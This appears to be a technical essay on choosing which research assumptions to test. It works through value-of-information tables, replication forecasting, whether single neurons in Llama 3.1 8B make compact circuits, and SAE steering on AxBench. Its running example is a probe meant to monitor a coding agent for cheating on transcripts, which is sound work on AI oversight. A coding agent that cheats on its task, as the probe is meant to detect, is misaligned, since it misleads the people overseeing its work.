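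The team can estimate $d$ and $f$ by running the test on cases where it knows the answer. To estimate $d$, it could build a probe it knows is bad, such as one trained to detect long files, and see whether the test catches it. To estimate $f$, it needs to know how much results vary by chance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and human experts design machine learning experiments. The strongest experts measured the variation between identical runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models in the comparison, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

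With invented numbers for the other beliefs, and the same false-alarm rate and cost throughout, the list looks like this:

| Belief | Chance false | Detection | Days saved | Test days | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe works on real transcripts | 15% | 70% | 126 | 3 | 9.4 |
| Raters agree about cheating | 20% | 80% | 40 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Single neurons are no use | 30% | 50% | 30 | 5 | −1.2 |
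| The probe works on next year's model | 50% | 70% | 0 | 10 | −10.5 |

The most doubtful belief comes last because nothing in the six-month plan depends on it. If time is short, the rater test should probably go first, since it returns 4.6 days for one day's work, while the transcript test returns about 3.1 days for each day's work. The two values can't simply be added, though, because if the raters disagree badly, the team may change the plan so much that the transcript test no longer matters.

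The table also suggests one reason common beliefs stay untested. Testing the neuron belief isn't worth five days to one team. If three teams each stood to save 30 days, the test would be worth about 7.8 days to them together, but none would have a reason to run it alone.

### What it means when a test finds nothing

Most tests of beliefs that are probably true will find nothing wrong. In the transcript example, this happens 30% of the time if the belief is false and 90% of the time if it is true. The chance that the belief is false after such a null result is therefore

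$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.3}{0.15 \times 0.3 + 0.85 \times 0.9} \approx 0.056.$$

So the risk falls from 15% to about 5.6%, still slightly above the 4.5% threshold. A second three-day test would save about one day more than it takes, provided it could catch what the first one missed. Rerunning the same test on similar data wouldn't do that.

An alarm is not conclusive either. It raises the chance that the belief is false to about 55%, so almost half of all alarms would be false. The formula therefore includes the effort of investigating them, and a team shouldn't abandon a plan on the first bad result.

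Now suppose the team runs a quicker, less careful test that catches a false belief only 20% of the time. To favor the careful test in the comparison, we keep everything else the same, including the three days.

| | 70% detection | 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Net value in days | 9.4 | −0.1 |
| Chance of falsehood at which the test pays | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Chance false after a null result | 5.6% | 13.6% |
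| Chance false after an alarm | 55% | 26% |

The weak test roughly breaks even under the formula, but the formula leaves out the harm a null result can do. Such a result leaves the belief nearly as doubtful as before. If colleagues hear "we tested that and it was fine" and treat the risk as 5% or less, they are worse informed than if nobody had run the test. A quick, failed attempt to use a method misleads in the same way, because it sounds like confirmation that the method doesn't work.

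### How far forecasts can replace tests

Asking people what they expect takes much less effort than running an experiment, and psychologists and economists have measured how well it works. In their studies, researchers forecast whether published findings will replicate, and other researchers then run the replications. The forecasters often trade in a prediction market, where a contract pays out if the finding replicates, so its price can be read as the crowd's estimate of the probability of replication.

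Dreber and colleagues ran prediction markets on 44 psychology studies, and the markets were 70% accurate, according to Harvard University's release about the work, *Prediction markets can help identify research results* (2015). *Predicting replicability* (2021), by Gordon and colleagues, pools four forecasting projects and finds that markets were right for 73% of 103 findings. The largest exercise so far, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and colleagues, collected forecasts for 3,000 papers, but only 37 replications were available to check them against. On those, markets were right 73% of the time and structured discussion groups 68%, and both had an AUROC of 0.76.

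Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, report that market traders expected 70% of 28 classic findings to replicate, and 57% did. In pooled data from earlier markets, forecasts exceeded the actual replication rate by an average of 14 percentage points. A team that asks colleagues for $p$ should probably raise the answer.

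Suppose a forecast is right 73% of the time, whether the belief is true or false. For the transcript belief, a pessimistic forecast raises the chance that it is false from 15% to about 32%, and an optimistic one lowers it to about 6%. Even 6% is above the threshold at which the test is worth running, so the forecast can change this belief's place on the list but can't justify skipping the test.

These studies concerned whether repeating an experiment would give the same result, mostly in social science. Predicting which AI method will work seems to be harder for people. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), panels of five language-processing researchers judged which of two research ideas had performed better, for 45 pairs. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs, no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that was fine-tuned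 on past results and could search for papers was right for 29. The sample is small, but the same system was right for 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. Models without the fine-tuning did no better than guessing, partly because the scoring counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places.

By October 2026, frontier models were making useful predictions without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five of them how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes. It predicted the size less well, with a squared correlation of 0.49 between predicted and actual changes, and all five models underestimated large effects. The correlation also varied between tasks, from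 0.94 for classifying toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. The 82% may overstate how well the models can judge research ideas meant to improve the score, since the experimenters had requested half of the changes in the hope of making it worse.

Records of earlier experiments help predict which new ones are worth running. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), a language model ranked untried experiments by expected benefit, and the average rank correlation with the real results was 0.51. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the model was also given records of past experiments in the same setting. Records from other settings helped less, and could mislead a simpler method that predicts from the most similar past experiments. That method predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a network's weights, would improve a small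 language model, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. The variant made the small model worse; its standard recipe already used Muon. The language model that ranked experiments had predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

Fully automated forecasts of replication have been less reliable. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), none of three automated systems could consistently predict which social science claims would replicate. The organisation then ran a public competition, and its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* show that performance varied widely between rounds. No team beat an uninformed baseline in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third. Even in the third round, 61% of the claims that the systems rated highest replicated,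 compared with 29% of those they rated lowest, which is a large enough difference to make the ratings useful for ranking claims.

A convincing explanation for a belief is weaker evidence than it feels. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models about recent scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. No model was right more than 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

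People may still be better than models at knowing when they can't predict a result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models and human experts on predicting the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models' accuracy was 14–26%, and the experts' was about 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome. Those models were older than the ones Bansal and colleagues tested, so the gap may have narrowed. Either way, it is worth asking a colleague both what they expect an experiment to show and whether anyone could know the answer without running it.

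### Nobody can test everything

A project rests on dozens of beliefs, and a team that tested them all would never start the project itself. Even money set aside for checking runs out quickly. Isager and colleagues mention a Dutch fund of 3 million euros for replication studies that could support only about 10% of the proposals it received each year.

But most beliefs on the list don't need a test, because the result wouldn't change the plan. Before running a test, the team can write down what it would do if the belief were true and if it were false. If the two answers are the same, $W$ is zero and the test would only take up time, however doubtful the belief is. Isager and colleagues discuss a suggestion that any paper with 100 citations should have had a replication attempt. That rule may be sensible for a whole field, but it is a poor one for a single project, because the project may depend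 more on an obscure choice of training data than on a famous result.

For the tests that remain, a time limit keeps their length close to what the team assumed. In the transcript example, the test is expected to save about 12.4 days, before subtracting the time it takes, so a test planned for three days would lose more time than it was expected to save if it took three weeks. There is little direct evidence on how well such limits work. Jaffe and Sherburn made one AI model think for longer between experiments, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used its computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently, but the uncertainty range included no improvement, and any gain could also have come from the model reading more widely.

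If the team reaches the time limit without an answer, it can decide whether a few more days would finish the test, ignoring the days already spent. If it stops, the chance that the belief is false is still about 15%, and the project's notes should list the belief as untested rather than report a null result.

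## Checking a belief that something cannot be read: single neurons

Researchers who avoid single neurons usually believe that most neurons are polysemantic and that an explanation built from neurons would therefore need far too many of them to be useful. By 2023 there was plenty of evidence for polysemanticity but much less for the claim about the size of explanations, and in 2026 Arora and colleagues showed that this second claim is false for a standard test task.

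### How the belief became common knowledge

Some of the evidence came from looking at neurons directly, such as the one that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Other evidence came from toy models. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data with more features than the networks had dimensions. When few features were active at a time, the networks represented them as overlapping combinations of dimensions, which is called superposition. This showed that networks can use superposition, but not that any particular language model does.

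Comparisons of neurons with SAEs relied on automatic interpretability. One language model reads passages on which a unit is active and writes a description, which a second model uses to predict where the unit will be active in other text. The unit is scored on how accurate those predictions are. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) report in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that SAE features score much better than neurons, even when only the most active neurons in a layer are counted.

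Paulo and colleagues also write that it is "now widely recognized" that most neurons are polysemantic. They cite the study of tiny networks and a 2018 study of how word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) combine a word's different senses. Neither study examined neurons in a large language model. The statement may well be right, since better evidence existed, but the cited studies don't contain it.

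Other researchers started from this belief. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) say that circuits of neurons are unsuitable for many uses because neurons are polysemantic and hard to interpret, so they built circuits from SAE features instead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on the features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes a "flurry of work" on SAEs after two papers in 2023 used them to extract interpretable features from transformers.

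A transcoder, like an SAE, is a wide, sparse network, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so researchers can trace a computation through it. Paulo and colleagues recommended that the field move from SAEs trained on MLP outputs to transcoders. Their main comparison covers SAEs and two kinds of transcoder, but not neurons.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, start from the premise that neurons activate in unpredictable patterns that match no human concept. They trained new language models whose weights are mostly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. On simple Python tasks, circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar training loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 units and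 9 connections. But such models are so inefficient to train and run that the researchers think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

These projects may have been worthwhile even if single neurons can be read, because nine connections are much easier to follow than hundreds. But the belief still influenced what people built and what they left out of their comparisons.

### The agreement test

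Arora and colleagues reused a benchmark for subject–verb agreement, and much of the code, from Marks and colleagues. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and should prefer "are" to "is". Each example is paired with a counterfactual, here "The parent", for which the preference should reverse. The benchmark has four sentence templates, and the harder ones put other words between the subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

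For each template, the researchers used 300 training pairs to estimate how much each unit inside Llama 3.1 8B contributes to the choice of verb. They kept the $k$ units with the highest scores as the circuit $C$, and tested it on 40 new pairs. In the test, they set every other unit to its average over a dataset and measured

$$m(C,x) = C(x)_{y} - C(x)_{y'}.$$

Here $C(x)_y$ is the partly ablated model's score for the correct verb $y$ after input $x$, and $y'$ is the same verb in the wrong number. Faithfulness, as before, is the circuit's average $m$ divided by the intact model's, after subtracting the fully ablated model's $m$ from both. Completeness is the same ratio for the model with only the circuit ablated.

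Suppose the intact model scores the correct verb 4.0 higher than the incorrect one on average, and the fully ablated model scores it 0.2 higher. If the difference is 3.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 3.6/3.8, or about 0.95. If the difference is 0.4 without the circuit, completeness is 0.2/3.8, or about 0.05. A high completeness score would mean that the rest of the network can also produce the correct verb, so the circuit is only part of the explanation.

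The researchers varied $k$ to see how many units each kind of circuit needs. They compared neurons with features from ready-made SAEs, which had eight times as many units as the activations they were trained on.

### Measuring before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues report that earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output as the "neurons". When they instead used the activations inside the block, just before its second matrix (the down-projection), and changed nothing else, circuits became about 100 times smaller.

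The choice of units can matter a lot, even in a simple case. Suppose one neuron is active on plural subjects and the other neurons in the block are inactive. That neuron fully explains the block's output. The down-projection multiplies its activation by a column of 4,096 weights, which spreads it over all 4,096 output coordinates. A researcher who treats those coordinates as units will find thousands of them involved, each with a small share, and conclude that the model stores grammatical number diffusely.

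One reason to expect the inner coordinates to be meaningful is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons before it would change what the network computes. No such function acts on each output coordinate separately, and later layers could read the same information from a rotated version of those coordinates. Arora and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their result. They also found that the inner neurons' scores had more extreme values, so fewer neurons added up to the same total effect.

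### A better way to score neurons

After this change, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The remaining gap came from how the researchers chose neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and the benchmark counts the same neuron at two tokens as two units, so ablating each unit in turn would take far too long. Researchers instead estimate the effect of each ablation from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the preference $m$ changes as one activation changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every neuron.

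The trouble is that a gradient at one point can be a poor guide to a large change. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages it over $n$ steps between the neuron's activation on the twin, $v(x')$, and on the original, $v(x)$:

$$\text{IG}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v(x')+\frac{i}{n}\Delta v}, \qquad \Delta v = v(x)-v(x').$$

With $n=10$, as in these experiments, this needs ten backward passes, and the estimate can still be noisy in deep networks. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe an alternative that needs only one, which Arora and colleagues had developed independently. It computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, in which the nonlinear parts behave as constant multipliers:

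$$\text{RelP}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial v}.$$

To build the copy, RelP first runs the real model on the input and records how strongly each attention head attends to each token, how much each normalisation step rescales its input, and how much each nonlinear function lets through. It freezes these numbers for the backward pass. The MLP blocks in models like Llama also multiply two signals together, and multiplying each signal by its gradient and adding the results counts the product twice. If the signals are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but this sum is $2\times3 + 3\times2 = 12$. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such multiplication. Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to choose neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

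With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly what SAE features achieved. That is fewer than one in 10,000 of the units available on a five-word sentence.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had run the same agreement tasks on Pythia-70M, a much smaller and older model, using neuron circuits of the earlier kind. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. RelP improved those neuron circuits, but a large gap remained. The models differ too much for a clean comparison, but together with the hundredfold effect in Llama, this result suggests that where researchers measured mattered more than how they scored. RelP's advantage also depends on the unit being ranked. When Arora and colleagues ranked whole attention heads and MLP blocks on another benchmark, RelP tied with a plain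 gradient method, at an average error of 0.08.

### Beyond matched pairs

Matched pairs make the task easy, because whoever writes them must already know which contrast matters. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the selection without the pairs, comparing each activation with zero instead. Neurons still gave smaller circuits than the other options. Results were similar for two Gemma 2 models, though there Arora and colleagues describe neurons as approaching or competitive with SAEs, which is a weaker result than a tie.

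The researchers also reproduced an Anthropic case study of a Claude model, which had used a more elaborate kind of transcoder. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could retrieve "Austin" directly or first work out "Texas". RelP selected 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these neurons fell into the same six groups as in the Claude study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

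The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling changed the top answer for five of the six groups, all but the "state" group. This test was easy to pass, because the researchers chose the neurons by hand and could choose a different constant for each group. A test on a single neuron from the "say a capital" group is more convincing. Across 50 similar questions, scaling that neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

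### Small circuits and readable neurons

None of this shows that a person can read the neurons in a circuit. A circuit of 200 neurons would get the same faithfulness score whether or not the neurons had clear meanings. Gao and colleagues make the same point about their own results, calling circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post that replicates their main findings, adds that searching for the smallest circuit can produce misleading explanations. Arora and colleagues instead rank neurons by their effects in the intact model, which should make misleading explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

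Automatic descriptions of neurons can miss what the neurons do. Arora and colleagues asked Llama to solve 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons that matter only when the sum ends in a particular digit. They found at least one strong example for each of the ten digits. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 had an AUROC of 0.999, yet its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. A search through so many neurons could find strong matches by chance, so they ran the same search for remainders that should play no role in decimal addition, such as those from dividing by 3 or 7. Those AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

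The arithmetic neurons therefore seem to be real and fairly simple, and the descriptions did not capture what they do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports this using a different approach, identifying 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. When the researchers set all the other neurons in the layer to zero, the model still solved 86% of the problems, compared with 95% normally.

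One reason for bad descriptions is that they are usually based on the text immediately around the token where a neuron is active. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured which earlier tokens had caused their strongest activations. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. The paper's system therefore describes groups of neurons, using the input tokens that activate them and the output words they promote. On the capitals task, the paper scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict a group's measured effects. The system's descriptions and human ones did about equally well for effects of the input, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78, but the system's did better for effects on the output, with 0.81 against 0.65. The system had the advantage of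 keeping the best of several attempts.

A test of whether neurons are less readable than SAE features should have people look at both without knowing which is which. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of this kind on Gemma 2 2B. One of the researchers looked at 50 random neurons, 50 SAE features and 50 transcoder features in shuffled order, each with ten passages that activated it. The researcher could find no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons, 35 of the SAE features and 23 of the transcoder features. Transcoders did better mainly because more of their features tracked surface patterns, such as a single word or punctuation mark. With one rater and 50 units of each kind, the test could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and SAE features. Even so, a rater who had seen only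 the neurons would probably have blamed polysemanticity for the lack of clear patterns.

### Where learned features still do better

The most detailed reply so far is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). Shabalin also co-wrote the 2025 paper that recommended transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with matching input and output weights. In the later layers of the models they examined, these copies typically account for about half or more of all feature activations.

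Ye and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, only 3.2% of transcoder features closely matched a neuron, and 66% resembled none. Most of the disagreement comes from how the two teams counted. Ye and colleagues counted every feature once, compared only the output weights, and used a much stricter threshold for a match. Features that copy neurons are a minority, but they are active more than ten times as often as the others, so they make up a much larger share of activations. They are also rare in early layers.

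Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. Features that reflect the model's own structure should appear in both. At the largest size, with about a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. At smaller sizes, copies of neurons made up 62% to 78% of the shared features. This counts against the view that transcoders reveal the true units underlying polysemantic neurons, at least for MLP blocks.

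But the same experiments support part of the original belief. An automatic test measured how distinctive each unit's activating examples were. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the test included weaker ones. In one example, the model had to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons were active, while a transcoder had clean "red" features, each of which was a mixture of two to four neurons.

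Learned features also do better than neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then checked whether the passage that most activated each one contained it. The passage contained the phrase for about 76% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Yet the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988 as phrase detectors. A neuron can rank nearly all test cases correctly and still respond most strongly to something else, so a high AUROC doesn't establish what a neuron represents.

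These results come mostly from automatic measures on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, but they suggest that researchers can start with neurons, and may not need anything else, to find which parts of a model determine whether it outputs "is" or "are". Neurons are still likely to be inadequate for projects that need one unit per phrase, or a label that holds whenever a unit is active, even weakly.

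### Was the rejected option given its best implementation?

A negative result about a method applies only to the version that was tested. The natural check is to find out which version the experiment used and whether someone who wanted the method to succeed would have chosen it. In several comparisons where neurons did badly, the experiment used a version that such a person would not have chosen.

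| Comparison | Neurons as first tested | Improved version | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit size, agreement task (Arora and colleagues) | MLP outputs: about 100 times larger than with inner activations | Inner activations chosen by RelP: about 200 neurons | SAEs: about the same |
| Automatic description score, Gemma 2 2B (Ye and colleagues) | All activations: 0.71 | Ten most active neurons per token: 0.77 | SAEs: 0.78 |
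| Matching the full model's predictions, Gemma 3 4B (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | Most active neurons only: worse than transcoders | The same, plus a trained linear correction: better than transcoders | Transcoders: between the two |

The linear correction is a matrix that adjusts the block's output after the weaker neurons have been removed. The matrix has to be trained, whereas uncorrected neurons need no extra training. The corrected neurons still reproduced the MLP block's output less accurately than transcoders did, even though the model's final predictions were closer to the original.

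In all three comparisons, the learned features were trained to be sparse, while the neurons were used with whatever default setup was easiest. This is common with baselines and can happen without bad faith, because people tune the method they are developing. A reader can check for it by listing the choices made for each method (where it is measured, how units are selected, what is trained, which settings were searched) and looking for any that were considered carefully for only one method. For neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping roughly the 64 most active per token and treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, since they often mean different things.

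A team can use this check to excuse any failure, because there is always another version to try. Here too, it helps to fix the list of improvements and a time limit in advance. The team should also apply the same improvements to the option it already prefers. Arora and colleagues did this in part by applying RelP to SAE features too, which helped slightly for SAEs trained on MLP outputs but not for those trained on the stream of information between layers. But their benchmark included no transcoders and no SAEs trained on the inner activations, where neurons had done so well. Neurons therefore tied only with the SAEs in the benchmark, and a better learned dictionary might still beat them.

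The check can also change whether a test is worth running. The team planning a monitor for a coding agent gave the belief that neurons are no use a 30% chance of being false, and a five-day test had a net value of −1.2 days. If the team already has labelled transcripts and working code for reading activations, training a probe on the most active neurons might take one day. With the other assumptions unchanged, the test is then worth

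$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 30 \;-\; 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 10 \;-\; 1 = 2.8 \text{ days}.$$

The team should test neurons as inputs to a probe, because that is how the monitor would use them. A small circuit for verb agreement provides little evidence about whether neurons can reveal cheating.

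## Checking a belief that a method fails: steering with sparse autoencoders

Neurons did badly in early comparisons partly because researchers had tested a weak version of them. The same may be true of steering with SAEs, which got low scores on the AxBench benchmark in 2025. Other researchers later got higher scores, but they usually changed several parts of the setup at once, so it takes some work to find out which change helped.

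### How AxBench scores steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on two sizes of the open model Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for SAE features. Language models wrote most of these labels.

In each test, the model answers an ordinary request while the researchers steer it towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-4o-mini then gives the answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: how well it includes the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

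$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

and it is 0 if any rating is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen give examples from their own use of the benchmark. They asked a model how to say "good evening" in French while steering it with an alcohol feature. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored $3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5$. When they asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, while steering with a China feature, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings is 1.

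Steering strength therefore matters, because stronger steering makes the model neglect the instruction. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept on ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it.

### What AxBench found

These scores are averages over both models and both layers. The methods that needed training data got up to 144 labelled examples per concept.

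| Method | How it steers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Learns a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | Retrains all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept | 0.543 |
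| Difference in means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the feature with the matching label | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Adds the direction of the feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.157 |
| Four other methods | Add a direction found from labelled examples | 0.026–0.127 |

SAEs were far behind prompting. They also lost to difference in means, which takes only a subtraction, on about 59% of concepts (counting ties as half). But they beat four methods that used the labelled examples, including a linear probe, which scored 0.098. Most methods of steering along a single direction therefore did poorly on AxBench, and SAEs ranked in the middle of that group.

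Readers mostly took away the message of the paper's subtitle, that even simple baselines do better. For example, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) cites the paper for the claim that SAEs are ineffective for steering compared with baselines like prompting. That is a fair summary of the results, but it omits a qualification in Wu and colleagues' discussion. They attributed the SAEs' poor performance at least partly to the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and suggested rerunning the benchmark when better labels became available.

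The belief was common enough for two groups to write rebuttals, but there is little evidence that it delayed any work. The first rebuttal appeared only four months after the benchmark. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority in 2025, but it had done its own experiments.

### Choosing features by what they make the model write

The first rebuttal, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), argues that people were steering with the wrong features. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that detects a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. For example, one feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary", but amplifying it didn't make the model write "primary". At high strength the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary".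 Amplifying a feature in a later layer, whose direction promotes the word "hair", produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues compute an output score:

1. They project the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary and keep the 20 tokens that it promotes most.
2. They give the model the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at its predictions for the next token, with and without strong steering.
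3. In each case they take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute $P = (1 - r/|V|)\,p$, where $r$ is its rank, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p$ is its probability.
4. The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it.

If steering with a feature raises "hair" from a very unlikely next word to the top prediction, with probability 0.8, the feature's output score is about 0.8. The "primary" feature scored 0.000005. Computing one score takes about six seconds on a single GPU.

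Features that scored well as detectors were mostly in the first half of the network, and features with high output scores were mostly in the last third. Few features scored well on both. When the researchers dropped features with low output scores, steering with the rest produced more of the words those features promote. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

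They then applied the filter to AxBench's concepts on the 9-billion-parameter model.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with only features scoring at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
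| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from better feature selection. But about 29% of the total gain at layer 20, and about 75% at layer 31, came from rerunning the benchmark before they filtered anything.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different order of averaging. AxBench describes taking the harmonic mean for each answer, while Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over five answers. Averaging first can never lower the score, and it can raise it a lot. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 1. Each answer has a harmonic mean of 0, so the average score is 0. Averaging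 the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 1, so the score is 1.

So the comparison with LoRA and prompting, whose scores came from AxBench's own procedure, probably favors the SAEs. The comparison between the filtered and unfiltered features is more reliable, because both used the new procedure. But the filter drops concepts that lack a good feature instead of finding better features for them, so the SAEs' score covers only the concepts they are good at, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. This may not matter if a project can choose among many features, but if it needs a particular concept, the filter may have removed it.

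### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 question-and-answer forums on the Stack Exchange network, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. Users tag their own posts, so someone who asks about baseball may add the tag "baseball".

The researchers measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active, and treated the feature as predicting a tag when that share exceeded a threshold. They then looked for pairs of features and tags with high precision (most posts that the feature picked out had the tag) and high recall (the feature picked out most posts with the tag), with an adjustment so that rare and common tags could be compared. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs.

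They steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model at layers 17 and 32. For each pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions and used cross-validation so that they never scored a strength on the answers used to choose it. They had tuned their method only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so they could test it on layer 17 and four forums they hadn't used for tuning. For most forums, the whole experiment runs within 24 hours on one node of H100 GPUs.

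With labels from several of the forums, SAEs scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, which scored roughly 0.6 on this model. The paper's title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", and they did outperform difference in means, but not prompting.

The match with LoRA is also less impressive than it sounds. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their scores with AxBench's published LoRA score, which came from different concepts and layers. When they reran prompting, its score rose too, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to write about than many of Neuronpedia's labels. LoRA's score might have risen for the same reason if they had rerun it too.

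They reply that easier topics can't explain everything. Of the three ratings, only the concept rating depends on the label. SAEs scored well below prompting on this rating with Neuronpedia's labels, and the gap mostly closed with the new labels. This is reasonable evidence that the selected features produce the topics in their labels. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they could not steer well with the SAEs they tried.

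### Which change helped?

The two rebuttals suggest four explanations for AxBench's low scores: the strength, the features, the labels and the judge.

Strength is the easiest to rule out. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, which would be an obvious handicap. But AxBench reports choosing the strength "independently for every concept" and plots how the best strengths varied. Jørgensen and Hansen's own results also suggest that strength doesn't explain the low scores. When they steered with 100 random features and Neuronpedia's labels, the scores were about as low as AxBench's. Anyone who reads only the rebuttal could easily miss its mistake about strength, so the third step of tracing a belief, recording what the original experiment did, applies to rebuttals too.

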